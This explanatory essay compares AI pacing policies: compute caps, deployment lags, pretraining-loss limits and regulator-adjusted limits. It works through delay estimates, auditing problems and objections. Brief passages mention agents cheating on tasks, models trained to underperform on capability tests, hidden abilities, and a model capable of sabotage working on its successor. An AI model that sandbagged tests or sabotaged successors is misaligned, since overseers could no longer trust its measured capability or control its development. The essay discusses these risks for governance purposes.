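Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a burst of very fast progress that begins when AI does most AI research. Estimating such a delay requires a forecast of progress without the cap, the size of the cut in compute, and a rule for how much that cut slows research.

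The AI Futures Project, where both work, compares such policies in its simulation of AI progress. In one earlier run, it left 5% of compute for capability research, then added another 5% to account for the capability gains it expected as a side effect of safety research.

A much simpler calculation gives a similar delay. Going from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. Suppose that total compute quadruples every year and that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model of safety knowledge. Research speed then doubles every year with or without the cap, but the cap makes it √4.4, or 2.1, times lower throughout. If a milestone is t years away at full speed and T years away under the cap, then

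2^T − 1 = 2.1 × (2^t − 1)

| Time to milestone at full speed | Time under the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 34 months | 10 months |
| 3 years | 48 months | 12 months |

The delay is at most 13 months, however distant the milestone, because total compute grows 4.4-fold in that time and makes up for the cut. This maximum depends on how fast compute grows, not on the square root. If compute only doubled each year, the maximum would be about 26 months.

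Most of the extra time also comes early. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability range takes 15 months at full speed and the second half takes three. The same formula adds eight and a half months to the first half and about three weeks to the second. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness of fixed shares and would prefer the extra time to come late, when progress is more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research.

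Dean and Larsen expect a year to be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

#### What counts as capability research

Auditors can count chips, but they also have to decide what each experiment was for. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases.

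A safety team might build 500 realistic tasks to see whether agents cheat. Another team could train the next model on the same tasks to make it a better programmer. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the compute used to build the tasks would then count toward the cap. But when the safety team logs the work, it may not know how its colleagues will use the tasks.

Mistakes in classifying compute can shorten the delay noticeably. If a company reports that 15% of its compute advances capabilities, but another 5% also does, the real share is 20%. The cut is then 3.3-fold instead of 4.4-fold, and the maximum delay in the calculation above falls from 13 months to about 10.

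The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal avoids some of this sorting. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the code and results. If a company secretly used that compute for capability research, it would pay for work that also benefited its competitors. But companies wouldn't want to use their best production code in work they had to publish, so the safety research might be less relevant to their real systems. The group suggests starting with a 5% minimum, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it to perhaps 25% if the results are good.

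Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving compute to safety research delays new capabilities if the compute is taken from capability research, but leaves their dates unchanged if it is taken from customers.

### Making companies wait before they use new models

A deployment lag makes a company wait before using a new model for AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in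 new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Critics thought a 14-day wait was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself. Even if all work stopped during each wait, the six waits would total only 84 days.

Work wouldn't stop during a wait, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waits to the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Amodei hoped in his September essay that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but on these figures the proposed 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

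The AI Futures Project's best guess for a useful lag is nine months. How much this restricts a company depends on the pace of progress:

| Lag | Gap at 15 ECI points a year | Gap at 30 ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 60 days | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 9 months | 11 points | 23 points |

A lag set in months becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. The AI Futures Project expects such a lag to slow progress less than the project's compute minimums would at low capability levels, and more at high ones. This is an advantage over a fixed share of compute, which produces most of its delay early. The lag could also be easier to accept for people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since it will be only a small burden on them if they are right.

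A lag can also give the public time to react to a model, because customers may get it before the company's own research agents do. A long lag also postpones the date when a model capable of sabotage starts working on its successor. Instead of choosing a number of months, a company could freeze capability, so that no model above a set level could do AI research. A freeze would be stricter than a lag, because the permitted model would never improve.

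Although training has an end date, an auditor checking a lag would need nearly the same records as for a compute cap, and would still have to judge what counts as AI research. The auditor would have to show that no restricted model was helping with research on any of the company's chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could also have a customer's copy of the model do the research and bring back the results, or use a competitor's newest model.

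The start date is also open to dispute. Anthropic's wait begins when training ends and applies to models that advance the frontier. If a company updates one model every week, it isn't obvious when training has ended or which updates count as new frontier models.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The combination makes sense because a cap acts at once and a lag restricts more as AI becomes more useful to researchers. Short lags of 14 or 60 days add little to a cap, though.

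### Limiting capability through pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit for the models themselves, measured by pretraining loss and other quantities, and promise not to exceed it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full. Pachocki's example of a milestone for this is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects the next transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and the main auditing methods to get worse as models approach that range.

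It is very uncertain when companies would reach such a limit. The OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics has a loss of 0.76, which has to fall another 0.06 to reach 0.70. This would take five months at the steep slope that Cotra and Denain found since February 2026, but almost three years at the slope from before then.

A loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute cap when methods become more efficient. If they become three times as efficient, a company can improve its models quickly on the same compute, but it still can't train past the loss limit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute because better efficiency seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Developers also know a model's loss earlier than most of its benchmark scores.

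#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. The figures below come from his reply, as summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores are on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
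| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models gained 10 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against Pachocki's proposal, because an agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and allowed o3, which scored 149.

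A loss limit could also change what companies work on. If they can't improve pretraining, they have more reason to improve reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that this could be more dangerous. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. The limit could therefore lead to models that have the same loss but are harder to control.

These objections are strong against a rule that uses only loss. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses improvements outside pretraining, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan's alternative also combines measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But both men still have to specify the value of each measure at which a company must stop.

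#### Gaming and tokenizers

A company under a loss limit wants its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extreme case in which a company builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any piece of text containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. One such piece in the test text would make the model's average loss infinite, so it would comply with any limit.

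Auditors would notice that trick at once. They would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective to have the model predict several pieces of text at a time, or that chose data which happened to raise the model's loss. The company might have good technical reasons for either choice. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

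A limit on loss per token could treat equally capable models differently, even if every company is honest, because companies use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one company's tokenizer cuts the text into 1,250 tokens and the other's into 1,500. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, so a rule against going below 0.70 would stop only the second company.

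This problem is easier to fix than gaming. Dividing the total by the number of characters would give both models the same result. The companies would also have to use the same test text, which they don't do now, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared one fairly easily.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be worth having, although they prefer other kinds of pacing. But they think a company may already be able to use further reinforcement learning alone to turn one of today's pretrained models into a better AI researcher than any human. That AI researcher could then find ways to build stronger AI despite the limit. They treat this as a reason to add other limits rather than to reject the loss limit.

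### What builds up under each limit

Companies keep buying chips, training models or finding better methods while a limit is in force. When the limit ends or one company breaks it, this unused capacity can produce a jump in capability. The examples in the table use ECI points and the rates of progress from earlier sections.

| Limit | What builds up | What a company could do when it ends |
|---|---|---|
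| 15% compute cap | Compute serving customers or safety research | Use 4.4 times as much compute for capability research at once |
| 9-month deployment lag | Newer models that researchers couldn't use | Give its research agents a model 11 points better |
| Loss limit held for 2 years | Better pretraining methods | Gain about 12 points in a pretraining run of the same size |

The last figure assumes that pretraining methods keep becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year, which makes them 12 times as efficient after two years. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 11 points, a twelvefold increase adds about 12. A company that also bought more chips during those two years could gain more.

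Unused methods are the most worrying of these. Another country can steal an algorithm or hear about it from a departing employee, but it can't copy a data center. The methods are also ready to use, while a company that gets its research compute back still has to run the experiments. Unused models are less worrying than methods but more worrying than compute, since thieves can copy their weights but need a lot of chips to run them.

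Lifland therefore argues that pacing should slow software research as well as delay training runs. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting research on pretraining methods alongside the loss limit. Auditors would then have to decide which experiments count as pretraining research, so this kind of capability limit would need the same compute records as a compute cap.

A limit can still be useful even if progress might jump later. Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before. Governments could also loosen a limit in steps. If the compute share rose from 15% to 66% over two years, research would still speed up, but overseers could stop the increase at 30% if they were falling behind.

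### Letting a government adjust the limit

The SAFE AI Act, a congressional discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the recent pace, the best models would gain about 22 ECI points in that time.

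Noisy capability scores would make a limit on capability gains hard to enforce over short periods. If the limit is 8 points a year and a company is improving at 12, it will be only 2 points over its allowance after six months, a gap that noise could hide.

A company also can't directly choose to improve by 8 points, only how much research to do. The AI Futures Project's proposal therefore has the government measure capability and then adjust the compute shares. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, slowing from 12 points a year to 8 takes a 2.25-fold cut in research compute. The regulator could make that cut, measure again and correct it. This seems the most practical way to limit the pace, because the regulator can control compute and check whether the limit is working by measuring capability. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests to avoid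 a deeper cut, so auditors would need to inspect training as well.

The AI Futures Project would ideally drop both measures and limit risk instead. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. A company with strong safeguards could then advance faster than a careless one. The group calls this threshold enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow. But nobody can check a 1% estimate against past catastrophes, and companies would press the assessors to lower their figures. Companies would find it much harder to dispute their compute shares, although these are a cruder measure of danger.

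### The case against pacing

Slower progress delays benefits as well as dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a year's delay could mean many more deaths. He still thinks progress would seem fast at a slower pace. A compute cap would offset some of the loss by giving customers more use of existing AI. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. That helps with work today's models can do, but not with finding cures that require a stronger model.

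Karpf objects to letting AI companies set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone slows down. This is a good argument for outside auditors and public rules, but it isn't evidence that the present pace is safe.

The most common objection to such limits is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, while its lead in research is only a few months. One leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast, so the company could slow down somewhat and still keep up. Parrack adds that OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and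 a canceled release, so a steadier pace might cause less delay than it seems to.

Parrack's figures support a moderate slowdown better than a 15% cap. If both companies start with 66% of their compute in capability research and only the American one cuts its share to 15%, the American company ends up with about 80% of the Chinese company's research compute. To have twice the Chinese company's research compute, it would have to keep its share at 38% or more. Parrack also considers that China could pool its companies' compute or that export controls on chips could fail, either of which could leave the American company further behind.

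On the other hand, the AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slow down, their Chinese competitors will have weaker models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal. Parrack also wants to use the time to protect American laboratories from espionage, because a lead is worth little if another country can copy the model.

A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay in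 the lead.
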